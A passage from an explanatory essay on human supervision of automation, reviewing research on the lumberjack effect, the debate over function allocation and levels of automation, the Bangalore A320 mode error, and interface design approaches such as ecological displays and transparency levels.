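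Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation. People do significantly better with the highest than with either of the other two, which tie. There are three pairs of conditions, and the rankings agree on two of them. The usual version of tau for rankings with ties gives

τ = (2 − 0) / √(3 × 2) ≈ 0.82.

The numerator is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree minus the number on which they disagree. The terms under the root are the number of pairs that differ in automation and the number that differ in performance. Onnasch and colleagues averaged these values across the experiments.

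| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance on the automated task | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Routine performance on other tasks | 8 | +0.29 | 0.042 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

The directions of the correlations all fit the lumberjack effect. More automation went with better routine work and somewhat lower workload, but with less awareness and worse performance once people had to do the task by hand. In eight of the nine experiments that measured both kinds of performance, tau was more favourable for routine work than for work after a breakdown. In the ninth, both taus were zero.

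The evidence for the benefit is much stronger than the evidence for the harm. The p-values are one-sided, so they test only for effects in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would double them, leaving only the one for routine performance on the automated task below the usual threshold of 0.05. The results for awareness were especially mixed, with five of the 11 experiments finding a loss, four finding no effect and two finding a gain.

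Tau also measures how consistently the results follow a trend, not how large the differences are, so an average of −0.34 does not mean that people performed 34% worse. The calculation above requires the share of failures caught, which cannot be obtained from tau, so tau cannot be used to judge whether a particular increase in automation is worth making.

### Where the cost seems to rise

Onnasch and colleagues then looked at six experiments that ranged from automation that helps people analyse a situation to automation that helps them choose what to do. In these, the average tau rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. They argue that choosing an action keeps people aware of the situation, and that people lose this benefit when the machine chooses for them.

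The figure of −0.90 is striking, but at most three of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues also found the pattern by searching for factors that might explain their results, so it is a good hypothesis for new experiments to test. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke raise a similar worry about AI in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* They argue that AI decision aids often automate a person's analysis when their designers meant only to support it, which risks turning the person into a passive supervisor. If they are right, a designer may cross the boundary without noticing.

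The meta-analysis also casts doubt on the popular advice to choose a medium level of automation. Onnasch and colleagues found no threshold below which automation brought benefits without drawbacks. Most of the sources in Dickerson and colleagues' review recommended moderate levels, where the computer picks an action and a person approves or vetoes it, but these levels are already on the riskier side of the boundary.

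It is less clear how much of this is due to complacency. After a complete breakdown, people must do the automation's work by hand. They may do it badly because they have not been checking, but also because they are out of practice or do not understand the situation. Complacency is more likely when people have competing tasks, so if it were the main cause, we would expect the number of other tasks to affect the trade-off. Onnasch and colleagues saw no sign that it did, but with so few experiments, they could easily have missed such an effect. The awareness measure comes closer to measuring complacency, because it included errors such as following wrong advice or missing a problem the automation had not flagged.

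### Do the results apply to experts?

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. In a 2018 commentary, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning singled out the four studies that had used other people. Airline pilots in a full flight simulator did better in routine work with more automation. For air traffic controllers, the degree of automation made no significant difference on any measure. The other two studies had military personnel control simulated drones. In one, they did worse in routine work with more automation, and the other showed no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that there was little evidence for the lumberjack effect in complex work. There was also little evidence against it, since only the study of controllers had measured performance after a breakdown.

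Jamieson and Skraaning also question whether the degree of automation means much in a complex system. A US Federal Aviation Administration working group found that several airlines had based policies on a simple scale of automation levels, then dropped those policies after using them. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, automatic thrust and other features separately or in different combinations, which don't fit on a single scale. Jamieson and Skraaning also describe a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling where the speaker asked whether anyone found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes.

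In their own experiment, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), eight licensed operating crews worked in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room, with a computerised aid for carrying out procedures. Each crew worked once without automation of the procedure and once with each of three increasing degrees of automation.

In each scenario, the crew first tested the system that relieves excess pressure in the plant. This took about half an hour and involved opening and closing 16 small valves that control the main relief valves. One of the small valves failed and left a relief valve stuck open, and the correct response was to block that line by closing another valve. A disturbance elsewhere in the plant and, later, an automatic reactor shutdown brought the relief system into use, so the stuck valve caused trouble more than once while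 the crew was dealing with other problems.

The degree of automation had no significant effect on workload or on how well crews handled the failure. Situation awareness increased with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The degree of automation accounted for about 30% of the variation in awareness scores, a large effect for an experiment of this kind.

### The reply

In 2020 Wickens, Onnasch, Angelina Sebok and Dietrich Manzey raised five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" is the degree of automation).

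The most important is that the fault was a stuck valve in the plant, and the aid itself did not break down or give bad advice. An aid that helps people deal with faults, and keeps working, may well help more when it does more. On this view, the crews never faced the situation that the lumberjack effect describes, in which the automation itself fails.

The awareness measure was also unusual. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant measurements had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts. As Wickens and colleagues point out, an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Ratings that matched the experts' might reflect general knowledge of the plant, or an understanding that operators reached only after the worst was over. This objection is convincing and makes the reported gain in awareness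 hard to interpret. Pausing the simulation to ask operators what a gauge reads would avoid the problem, but it would also interrupt the work being simulated.

The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not test the trade-off as a whole. This is only a partial limitation, because the prediction about failures can be wrong regardless of routine performance.

Eight crews may also be too few to reveal a real difference. To address this objection, Jamieson and Skraaning added two more scenarios from the same series of experiments and again found no significant effect of automation on response time or task performance, with p-values of 0.78 and 0.70. They put the statistical power of this larger analysis, its chance of detecting a real effect, at 94%. That figure depends on how large an effect they were looking for, but the larger analysis weakens the objection.

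The last objection, from Wickens and colleagues, is that the operators' own opinions deserved more weight. The operators reported more trouble with being out of the loop as the degree of automation rose. Experienced operators may sense a risk that does not show up in a few simulator runs, but they may also have disliked an unfamiliar aid. Their ratings are a reason to keep looking for an effect on performance, but they do not show that one occurred.

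In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion and objected to a double standard, because the 2014 meta-analysis had itself accepted a wide range of indirect measures of awareness. The objection is fair, but it weakens the earlier evidence without strengthening their own.

### What counts as an automation failure?

The argument about the stuck valve grew into a wider one about how to define automation failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that researchers have defined it either too narrowly or too broadly to explain how people respond to it. They used three aviation incidents to show that automation can cause serious trouble without breaking down. It may act on data from a faulty sensor, conflict with another automated system, or hide a component's failure by compensating for it. The journal published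 15 commentaries in response.

The China Airlines 747 shows why the narrow definition, which counts only a breakdown of the automation as a failure, is unsatisfactory. The autopilot did what its designers intended until it could correct no further, so by that definition one of the best-known cases in the field involved no automation failure until its last moments. The feedwater controller that hides a leak would not count either, yet a supervisor most needs to be checking in these cases.

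Cooke's commentary, *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, goes further by placing failures within whole systems of many people and many machines. Mumaw argues instead, in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), that the main job of human factors is to specify how the interface conveys what the automation is doing, whether or not it has failed. This is close to Norman's position on the 747.

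A definition of automation failure can also be too broad. If it includes every bad outcome involving a machine, predictions about how people respond to automation failures cover too many situations for any experiment to test. Skraaning and Jamieson accept this and want a definition that researchers can turn into realistic scenarios. Experiments still fall short of this, since only two of 164 studies of automated driving staged a failure caused by the automation's supporting systems.

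The stuck valve falls between the two definitions. The aid was working, but it could not go on to the next step of the procedure because the valve had not closed, so the crew had to manage without it at that point. For the operators this was a failure worth studying, though an easier one to deal with than bad advice from a trusted aid, because people are more likely to ask why when an aid stops than when it continues as if nothing were wrong.

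### How much of the lumberjack effect survives

There is good evidence that automation improves routine work, although not every experiment found this benefit. There is decent evidence that it harms performance when the automation itself fails, in simple tasks done by people with little experience. The harm is probably greater when the machine chooses actions as well as analysing the situation. Designers should not assume that the effect occurs in every workplace, because the experiment with nuclear crews found no sign of it in their performance. But that experiment tested one aid in one kind of plant, and the plant failed rather than the aid, so it cannot show that the effect disappears among experts.

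The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Wickens and colleagues call the effect's relevance to complex workplaces an open question, which is compatible with Jamieson and Skraaning's statement that realistic experiments have so far revealed no reliable pattern. Wickens and colleagues also point to aviation accident reports, which often name a loss of awareness as a possible cause. These reports show that experienced crews do lose track of automated systems, but they leave out flights on which a crew noticed the problem and nothing happened, so they cannot be used to estimate how often crews lose track.

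This exchange does not overturn the evidence for complacency. The nuclear crews were in the middle of a demanding scenario, and all of them met a stuck valve in every run. An operator on an ordinary night shift, watching a controller that has worked for years, has much less reason to check it. Even if the experiment had shown that automation does not impair an alert crew's response to a fault, that operator might still miss one.

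A team deciding how much authority to give the feedwater controller can therefore expect operators to check it less as it proves reliable, and should be more cautious about letting it choose actions than about letting it display information. Price's objection about missing data still applies. In 1985 Price predicted that such data "probably never will" exist, and more than thirty years later Jamieson and Skraaning quoted the prediction and thought it had been right.

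## Do automation's effects on human work defeat function allocation?

Suppose someone did collect all the data on human performance that Price thought would never exist. If Dekker and Woods are right, designers still could not use those data to divide work between people and machines, because the data would describe the work as it was before the machine arrived. Their argument has four steps:

1. Allocation methods compare people and machines on one function at a time and give the function to whichever does it better. This makes sense only under the substitution assumption, that the rest of the work stays the same.
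2. The rest of the work does not stay the same. Automation gives people new tasks, requires new skills and makes new errors possible, so people's strengths and weaknesses are not fixed.
3. A comparison of strengths and weaknesses therefore cannot predict how well the people and the machine will perform together.
4. Designers should stop asking who does what, and ask how to make people and machines get along.

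Dekker and Woods call these effects qualitative, because automation changes the kind of work people do. If an autopilot removed half of a pilot's tasks and left the other half unchanged, its effect would be quantitative, and a list of abilities might be a reasonable guide to which half to remove.

### A mode error at Bangalore

Modern airliners have a flight management system, a computer that can fly most of a route once the pilots have entered it. The automation has many modes, settings that determine its goal and how it responds to the pilots' inputs. A typical airliner has about 25 modes for thrust, direction and vertical movement, according to Boeing researchers quoted by AeroSafety World (2008). A pilot makes a mode error by doing something that would be right in one mode while the system is in another.

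In February 1990 an Indian Airlines Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore, killing 92 people. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, explain how a mode called open descent contributed. In this mode the engines idle, the aircraft controls its speed by raising or lowering its nose, and the automation ignores any altitude limits in the programmed route. With the engines at idle, the aircraft can maintain its speed only by descending fast, which is dangerous near the ground.

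A pilot could enter open descent in three ways. He could select a lower altitude and pull the altitude knob, or pull the speed knob while the aircraft was in expedite mode. The third way was easy to use by accident. Once the aircraft was within 200 feet of its target altitude, selecting a lower altitude was enough to change the mode. Sarter and Woods think the pilot did this without realising how close the aircraft was to its target. He would have had no reason to expect a change of mode or look for one. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

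To avoid this error, a pilot had to know every way the system could enter the mode, including the one that needed no request. The pilot also had to know which programmed limits still applied in each mode, and which changes the system would make by itself when the plane reached an altitude or approached an unsafe speed. Monitoring became harder too, because the system could change mode without a command. Checking the mode after each command was no longer enough, and the pilot had to anticipate changes and look at the right small label on the display at the right time. Some displays made this harder than necessary. In one cockpit, pilots entered a rate of descent and an angle of descent in the same window, where 2,500 feet per minute and 2.5 degrees looked almost identical.

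Sarter and Woods tested how well pilots coped with such demands in a Boeing 737-300, which has a similar flight management system. Twenty airline pilots flew an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had considerable experience with the aircraft, and six were finishing their training on it. Most of the pilots handled routine tasks, such as changing the route, without difficulty.

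The pilots did much worse with unusual events. Before take-off, the experimenters asked each pilot how to abandon the take-off at 40 knots. At that speed the automatic throttle would push the power back up unless the pilot disconnected it. Sixteen of the 20 described pulling the throttles back and braking, but did not mention disconnecting the automatic throttle. Three of the 16 remembered this step when asked directly. Later, the experimenters cut off the signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, and some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking at the display the guidance had disappeared from.

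The question about take-off tested the pilots' knowledge, and a pilot who felt the throttles moving forward might still have disconnected them in time. The experiment is therefore better evidence of gaps in knowledge than of how often those gaps would cause accidents. But the pilots were qualified, most had experience on the aircraft, and the gaps concerned how the automation behaved in an emergency.

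A list of abilities would not have revealed any of this. Holding a speed and an altitude is repetitive, precise work that involves a lot of computation, so the Fitts list correctly favours giving it to a machine, which does it better. Keeping track of modes was not among the functions to allocate, because that job did not exist until designers had automated the others.

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, note that a mode error requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a system that responds differently to the same input depending on the mode. The same pilot could not make the error with a simpler system. Because assessing the pilot or the computer alone would miss the error, adding "remembering modes" to the list of things people do badly would not have helped much.

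### Jordan and Hollnagel

Nehemiah Jordan attacked the comparison of people and machines in 1963, when computers were still rare in control rooms and cockpits. Jordan accepted that the facts in the various versions of the Fitts list were correct, but thought it was a mistake to treat people and machines as comparable. Jordan argued that if engineers can describe a person's work in the same terms as a machine's, they can eventually build a machine to do it better, so the comparison will always end with the person's removal. Jordan wanted designers to treat people and machines as complementary, with people supplying flexibility and machines consistency.

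Fitts had noticed the same problem a year earlier. He wrote that if psychologists understood exactly how a person performs a function, engineers should be able to build a device that performs it as well or better. If the engineers failed, that would just show that the psychologists did not yet understand the function.

Jordan's objection is less radical than Dekker and Woods's, because a designer could accept it and still give the flexible work to people and the consistent work to machines. De Winter and Dodou describe Jordan's contrast as a reduced form of the Fitts list. Dekker and Woods reject the idea that people have fixed strengths. A pilot's skill at flying by hand depends partly on how often the autopilot flies the plane, and endoscopists may become worse at finding growths without AI after working with it.

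At the end of the 1990s Erik Hollnagel proposed another alternative, function congruence. What people and machines can do changes from moment to moment, and so does what the situation requires of them. Hollnagel therefore wanted designers to match functions to these changing needs and let the functions overlap, so that the system as a whole stays under control. During a descent, for example, the crew and the computer might both check the aircraft's height against the programmed limits, and either could correct the other.

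Function congruence is still a way of deciding who does what, though sometimes both the person and the machine will do a task, and the division may change during the flight. Overlap has a drawback, since each party has to know when the other is acting. According to de Winter and Dodou, Hollnagel later rejected function allocation itself, in work with Dekker and with Woods. That rejection goes further than function congruence requires.

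### Do allocation methods assume substitution?

Boeing made the substitution assumption with the 737 MAX. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down, partly so that it would handle like earlier 737s. Boeing insisted that pilots moving from those models needed no extra training, and the pilots were not told that the software existed. *The ironies of human factors* links the assumption directly to the aircraft's two fatal crashes.

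The assumption also persists in less dangerous work. Shukla, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities*, analysed more than 120 articles and 62 Reddit posts about AI in the design of websites and apps. Many of the designers expected AI to take over repetitive tasks and leave them more time for creative ones. One objected that having to verify the output undermined the time-saving argument. These are opinions, not measurements of time saved or lost, but verification is a new task, and simply subtracting the old tasks from a designer's workload leaves it out.

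The 1951 report that contained the Fitts list recognized that automation could affect human work. De Winter and Dodou point out that it urged "great caution" about assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over when they broke down. It also warned that pilots who relied too much on an autopilot might lose some of their skill. Fitts later regretted the list, and wrote in 1962 that he had fallen "into the trap of trying to make a list".

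Later methods are clearer exceptions to the first step of Dekker and Woods's argument. The model of stages and levels and the nuclear procedure both require designers to check how automation affects people's remaining work, so neither assumes that work stays the same.

Dekker and Woods would say that refining such methods doesn't fix the problem, because they still begin by dividing the work into separate functions. Shukla and colleagues repeat a related objection, that the size of the pieces is often arbitrary. "Flying the descent" could be one function or 20, and the 200-foot rule at Bangalore would appear only if the work were divided very finely. This is a good reason to distrust the first division, but an arbitrary division does much less harm if the team is willing to change it.

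### Is the new work predictable?

The evidence for the second step is strong. Mode errors are one example, and *The ironies of human factors* describes another from operating theatres. When hospitals introduced a computerised system for monitoring patients during heart surgery, staff had to rearrange it before each operation to follow rapid changes in blood pressure. They labelled the channels, reset the sensors to zero and called up a particular window. They did this so routinely that they called the result the "normal" screen.

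Automation can also change what managers expect of people. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) cites the "law of stretched systems", which holds that organisations use any improvement to demand more or faster work. If an aid saves a controller ten minutes an hour, managers may assign each controller more aircraft, leaving no extra time to check the aid. "Law" is too strong a word, since an organisation can choose to keep the slack, but designers who count on spare time should ask who will decide how it is used.

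The third step is right that comparing abilities cannot predict the new work, but designers have other ways to predict it. The operating theatre staff rearranged the screen before every operation, so a realistic trial with a few teams would probably have revealed the extra task. Sarter and Woods found the gaps in pilots' knowledge with 20 people and a training simulator.

Woods and Sarter's own recommendations depend on predicting how technology will affect people. They argue that features of an interface affect people "in predictable and sometimes negative ways", and they want organisations to evaluate new technology for its potential to create particular kinds of error. If designers can foresee a mode error well enough to design a display that prevents it, they can also ask whether the aircraft should have that mode. The critics therefore cannot call automation's effects too unpredictable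 for function allocation while relying on predictions of those effects to design interfaces.

Timing is a more serious problem for allocation. Designers decide early that a computer should be able to fly a descent, and they settle details like the 200-foot rule much later. A team that asks at the start whether pilots will know what the aircraft is doing may reasonably answer yes, because nobody has yet designed the feature that will confuse pilots. Once there is a prototype to test, changing the allocation is expensive, while changing a label or adding a training lesson is cheap. A method that allows for revision will therefore help only if the manufacturer is still willing to change the allocation at that stage.

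Even then, the testers have to try the right situation. Sarter and Woods uncovered the pilots' difficulties because they built the simulated flight around problems they had already found by surveying pilots and watching them train. The designers of a completely new system have no such record. They can use what is known about similar systems, but the first users will still run into some surprises.

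### Are the criteria real?

Methods that check the human job also need well-defined concepts. If "situation awareness" is just a vague label, asking whether a design preserves it reveals little. In 2004 Dekker and Hollnagel criticized such concepts as "folk models", using complacency as their main example. They argued that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a problem into measurable parts, that no evidence could prove them wrong, and that people apply them far beyond the situations they were meant for.

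Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, defending situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that many experiments support all three concepts, and that researchers can measure them through people's behaviour, physiological responses and self-reports. They also argued that the concepts are distinct from performance. For example, a person may do well despite a very high workload, and a designer would want to know this before adding another task.

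Dekker and Hollnagel's objection is right about many explanations of accidents. Saying that the A320 crashed because its pilot lost awareness of the mode mostly repeats that he did not know which mode it was in. The 200-foot rule and the inconspicuous label explain much more. The same objection applies to "mode awareness", a favourite concept of Woods and Sarter, so it does not count only against people who defend function allocation.

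The reply is stronger where researchers make a prediction before they know the outcome. For example, the prediction in the 1993 experiments on complacency would have failed if constant reliability had made no difference to how many failures people caught. A concept that can be tested in this way is more than a label. Such concepts are harder to measure in real workplaces, as the argument over how to score the nuclear crews' awareness showed. Control-room designers can therefore use the criteria, but they should say which measurement would make them change the design, so that a claim such as "the operators will have good situation awareness" can be tested.

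### Can designers stop asking who does what?

The last step of Dekker and Woods's argument is the weakest. Every automated system divides the work somehow, even if nobody planned the division. The A320's engineers had to decide what the aircraft would do when a pilot selected a lower altitude near the end of a descent. The computer could change the mode itself, ask the pilot to confirm the change, or wait for the pilot to make it. Asking how to help the pilot and the computer work together might have led the engineers to a better choice, but they would still have had to divide authority over the mode between the two.

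Some critics come close to accepting that these effects do not defeat function allocation. Bradshaw and colleagues say that designers who automate part of a task distribute the work and also create new ways for people and machines to depend on each other. This adds to allocation without abolishing it. Woods and Sarter recommend fewer and simpler modes as well as better displays, and removing a mode changes what the machine does.

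Every system has an allocation, but that does not show that a formal method of allocation is worth using. An engineer might concentrate on displays, controls and trials with users, and let the division of work emerge from many small decisions. Robert Fuld, writing in 2000, called function allocation a useful theory but "not a practical method". There is little direct evidence either way. The best argument for a method is that a deliberate decision is easier to question. If somebody wrote down why the computer had authority over the mode, a reviewer can challenge that reason.

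De Winter and Dodou's defence of the Fitts list supports something different again. They treat the list as a scientific theory and argue that it meets six criteria for a good one:

- plausibility,
- explanatory adequacy,
- interpretability,
- simplicity,
- descriptive adequacy,
- generalisability.

The theory's main idea is that people automate a function when a machine does it better, and that automating it otherwise has little point. De Winter and Dodou argue that this fits the history of aviation, robotics and driving, where machines took over routine control and people kept diagnosis and planning. The list is also easier to understand than some of its successors. One later model needed an elaborate calculation of a driver's workload just to set the time between messages on a car's display.

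This is a plausible account of what engineers tend to automate, and it explains why people still cite the list. The claim to generality was always the weakest, and de Winter and Dodou conceded in 2011 that some of the 11 statements might no longer hold. But even a perfect description of how engineers divide work would not show that they divide it well. Bainbridge criticised designers for automating what they can and leaving the rest to the operator. De Winter and Dodou say that the list, as a theory, is not meant to guide engineering decisions, so their defence does little to answer Dekker and Woods's objection to using it that way.

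De Winter and Dodou are more convincing when they criticise the alternatives. Theories of complementarity can remind designers of things they might forget, but they give no way to decide whether to automate a particular function, and it is hard to see what evidence would refute them. De Winter and Dodou cite Gavan Lintern's warning that engineers will not take human factors specialists seriously if those specialists abandon any concrete interest in allocation. The advice to make automation a "team player" is reasonable, but an engineer still needs to know what the machine should do when the pilot turns the knob.

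Critics who wanted to end function allocation have had a good deal of influence on it, and some researchers now combine the two positions. *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) cites Dekker and Woods in arguing that allocation must go beyond "who does what" and consider cooperation and ethics, but it still allocates functions. It also reports a 2019 review by Roth and colleagues, who concluded that allocation is fundamentally about exploring the trade-offs between alternative divisions of work. *Function allocation in complex systems* argues for involving the people who commission and use a system, instead of leaving specialists to make a series of narrow decisions about tasks. Other methods explicitly count the work of coordination.

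### The argument over levels of automation

In 2018 David Kaber, who had helped develop one of the best-known scales of automation, published a paper on the problems with such scales. According to a reply by Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber accepted that experiments gave inconsistent results and that the existing models might not describe how operators behave in complex systems, but he wanted to improve the scales by making them finer. They also report his argument that the scales were handy and that researchers should not discard them without a replacement. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that researchers should consider discarding them even without one.

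Their case rests partly on the weak evidence from realistic workplaces and partly on practitioners' experience. The airlines that had given up on a simple scale adopted policies that let pilots choose a suitable combination of automatic features. The oil drilling specialists had discussed levels of automation in five or six meetings before the 2014 workshop, and their speaker, Clinton Chapman of the oil services company Schlumberger, said the concept was not "fit for purpose" for designing automated drilling.

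Kaber pointed to driving as a counterexample, since the engineering body SAE had adopted a six-level scale for automated cars. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the scale leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, though both intervene in driving. Such a scale can still be useful for naming broad types of car, but it is a poor guide to everything a driver has to supervise.

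Kaber defends the scales on the grounds that there is no replacement for them. That defense is weak if the scales are meant to predict performance, because a bad prediction is no more reliable when nobody has a better one. In a dangerous workplace, it may be safer to admit ignorance and run a trial. The defense is more reasonable if designers use the scales only to describe their options. The scales give them useful terms for distinguishing a computer that acts with a pilot's approval from one that acts unless the pilot objects, even if nobody can predict how much that difference will affect safety.

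The examples are also much stronger evidence against a single scale than against allocation. An airline that lets its pilots combine the autopilot and automatic thrust as they see fit is letting them allocate functions during the flight. According to Bradshaw and colleagues, a US Defense Science Board task force reached a similar position in 2012. It advised the Pentagon to stop debating levels of autonomy, arguing that a mission involves many functions at once and that each can be allocated differently at a given time.

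Jamieson and Skraaning list questions that research on levels of automation had not helped them answer when they worked on plans for highly automated nuclear plants. One was whether a single operator should handle all communication with the automation or the whole crew should share it. A scale from manual to automatic does not cover that question, but it is still about who does what.

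## How is interface design supposed to keep people attentive?

People who work with automation need some way of knowing what it is doing. Norman thought that most of the trouble arose because they lacked this information, and that critics were wrong to blame too much automation. The autopilots of the 1980s could handle routine flying but not every abnormality. Norman called this an intermediate level of intelligence, and wanted designers to make machines either more intelligent or less.

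One of Norman's cases ended better than the China Airlines flight. In a 1987 incident report, a three-engine airliner had just levelled off at 35,000 feet when the second officer noticed the fuel in one tank falling, although he was feeding all the engines from another. The captain sent him into the cabin to look at the wing, and then saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. When the pilots disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft tended to roll. Fuel was streaming from the wing, and the autopilot had been correcting for an imbalance of about 2,000 pounds.

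The autopilot had turned the wheel in plain view, but neither pilot noticed until the second officer's remark gave them a reason to look. Norman later took part in an informal re-enactment in a NASA simulator, where the second officer missed the wheel's position despite having read the incident report. This was a single run, but it suggests that telling people about the problem may not fix it.

Designers leave feedback out because the automation works without it. For example, an engineer whose job is to keep the wings level has finished once they stay level. Adding a warning for one known problem, such as an unusually large correction, is easy. But the next incident will involve some other system, and Norman thought a general solution would need a machine that could monitor its own monitoring and reason about what the aircraft's settings imply, which nobody could build in 1989. Current AI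 models can probably do much of that reasoning, though knowing when to interrupt a busy crew is a separate problem.

Norman's comparison with a human first officer slightly overstates how well human crews perform. He cites a United Airlines simulator study in which captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated during an approach. A quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground, and the other crew member took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise the problem and correct it. This suggests that people are bad at supervising a human or machine that usually does the job well.

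Norman later sounded less hopeful, writing in an essay on automated cars that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because the people supervising it become complacent. This view is closer to Bainbridge's. It leaves open what feedback could do for a driver who has already learned to stop looking.

### Seeing and redirecting the machine

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, turned this kind of complaint into two requirements. Observability means people can see what the automation is doing, and what it will do next, relative to the state of the process. Directability means people can easily redirect the automation when they see a need to. Christoffersen and Woods argue that many combinations of people and machines perform adequately only because the people work around machines that communicate little.

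The feedwater controller illustrates both. A display that shows only the water level hides what the controller is doing. An observable controller would also show that the valve has opened from 50% to 70% over the past two hours and will reach its limit in another hour. A directable one would let the operator cap the valve at 75%, or set a lower target level, and leave the rest to the controller. If the only choices are full automation and full manual control, an operator who mildly suspects a problem will probably do nothing.

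The four difficulties of supervision are limited capacity, lapses of attention, misplaced trust and faded skill. Observability mainly helps with capacity, because the operator no longer has to reconstruct what the controller has been doing. It can also correct misplaced trust if the operator looks at the interface. Directability helps indirectly with faded skill, because capping a valve takes less skill than controlling the water level by hand. But an operator who only ever caps the valve gets even less practice at manual control.

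Neither requirement includes a method for meeting it. In slides for a Norwegian seminar, Woods (2025) was still asking how to design AI agents to be "collaborative players" when something disrupts the work.

### Ecological interface design

Ecological interface design is a more definite method. It starts from a criticism of control rooms that give every sensor its own indicator. *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1990) illustrates the problem with an imaginary person who ties a shoe by typing commands to a pair of robotic arms. The person cannot see the shoe and has only 15 meters showing the coordinates of each lace, each arm and the shoe. The meters provide all the data, but tying a bow or noticing a broken lace would be extremely difficult.

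Operators often most need to know how measurements relate to each other, for example to tell whether water is going missing. If the display has one indicator per sensor, they have to know the relevant formula and do the arithmetic themselves, perhaps during an emergency. Van Paassen, Borst and colleagues (2018) write in *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* that older interfaces typically contained the necessary data but did not make the important relationships stand out. Vicente and Rasmussen want the display to turn those relationships into visible shapes, and also to support the slower reasoning that unfamiliar faults require.

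The method has two stages, analysis then design, as Lou and Jamieson explain in their work on a display for a boiling water reactor's condenser. The analysis usually includes an abstraction hierarchy, which describes the same equipment at several levels, usually five, from its purpose down to its physical details. The table applies these five levels to a simple water tank with a pump, an inlet valve and an outlet valve.

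| Level | The tank |
|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Supply 8 litres of water a second without overflowing or running dry |
| Abstract function | Conservation of mass: water in, minus water out, equals the change in the amount stored |
| Generalised function | Pumping, storing and draining |
| Physical function | This pump, these two valves, and what each can do |
| Physical form | The size, position and material of each part |

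Moving up a level explains why something is there, and moving down explains how it works. For instance, the inlet valve is there to regulate filling, which keeps enough water in store. The lower levels depend on the particular equipment. The blog post *Up and down the abstraction hierarchy* (2022) gives the example of a car, which needs some mechanism for turning stored energy into motion, whether an electric motor or a combustion engine.

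The second row of the table is the one that an ordinary display leaves out. If the tank has straight sides and a base of area *A*, then

*A* × rate of change of level = inflow − outflow.

Suppose the tank's base is 2 square metres, the inflow is 10 litres a second and the outflow is 8. The tank gains 2 litres a second, so the level should rise by 1 millimetre a second, or 6 centimetres a minute. If it rises by only 3 centimetres a minute, then either 1 litre a second is going somewhere else or a sensor is wrong.

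An operator could work this out from three gauges, but hardly anyone would do so every few minutes for a whole shift. A designer could instead draw two arrows beside the tank, one for how fast the level should be changing and one for how fast it is. The arrows match in normal operation, whatever the flows are, and separate if water leaks out. If an automatic controller holds the level steady while the tank leaks 2 litres a second, the level gauge looks normal. But the inflow is 10 litres a second and the outflow is 8, so the first arrow points upwards while the second shows no change. The same principle would expose the feedwater leak, though the shrinking and swelling of bubbles would make that display harder to design.

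The method mainly addresses capacity, because the display does the arithmetic. It also makes up for some missing skill, since an operator can use the conservation of mass to reason about an unfamiliar fault. In *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design*, Vicente tested the method on this sort of problem, using a simulated plant with two reservoirs. The method helps attention only indirectly. Operators can notice two arrows that disagree more easily than a mismatch among three numbers, but they still have to look at the display.

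Aviation displays apply the same idea. Van Paassen and colleagues describe one that draws the aircraft's best climb against the terrain ahead, so the pilot can see whether to climb straight over a mountain or turn. Because of standard instruments and pilot certification, such displays must at first be added alongside the existing instruments, which gives the pilot one more thing to look at.

This method is also in tension with Norman's advice. Van Paassen and colleagues suggest that as automation takes over more of the inner control loops, the functions it controls become less relevant to the operator's display. This makes sense for someone planning a mission, but keeping the wings level was also a function the automation controlled, and the evidence of the failed engine appeared there. A designer who leaves such functions off the display should at least show the operator any unusual corrections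 the automation makes.

### Showing reasons and confidence

An ecological display shows the process, but a person may also need to understand the automation's plans. In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed three levels of transparency for automated agents, modelled on the three parts of situation awareness. At level 1 the interface shows the agent's current state, goals and actions. Level 2 adds the reasoning behind them and the constraints the agent takes into account. Level 3 adds the agent's predictions and how uncertain they are.

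For the feedwater controller, level 1 might be "opening valve to 70%". Level 2 would add that the water level had fallen although the demand for steam had not changed, and level 3 would add that the valve would probably reach its limit within the hour. The reason given at level 2 should make an operator suspicious, because a steady demand for steam should not need more water.

Transparency is mostly meant to correct misplaced trust by showing people the reasons for a machine's output, so that they can judge when to trust it. It can also save them some work, although a busy operator may have no time to read the reasons.

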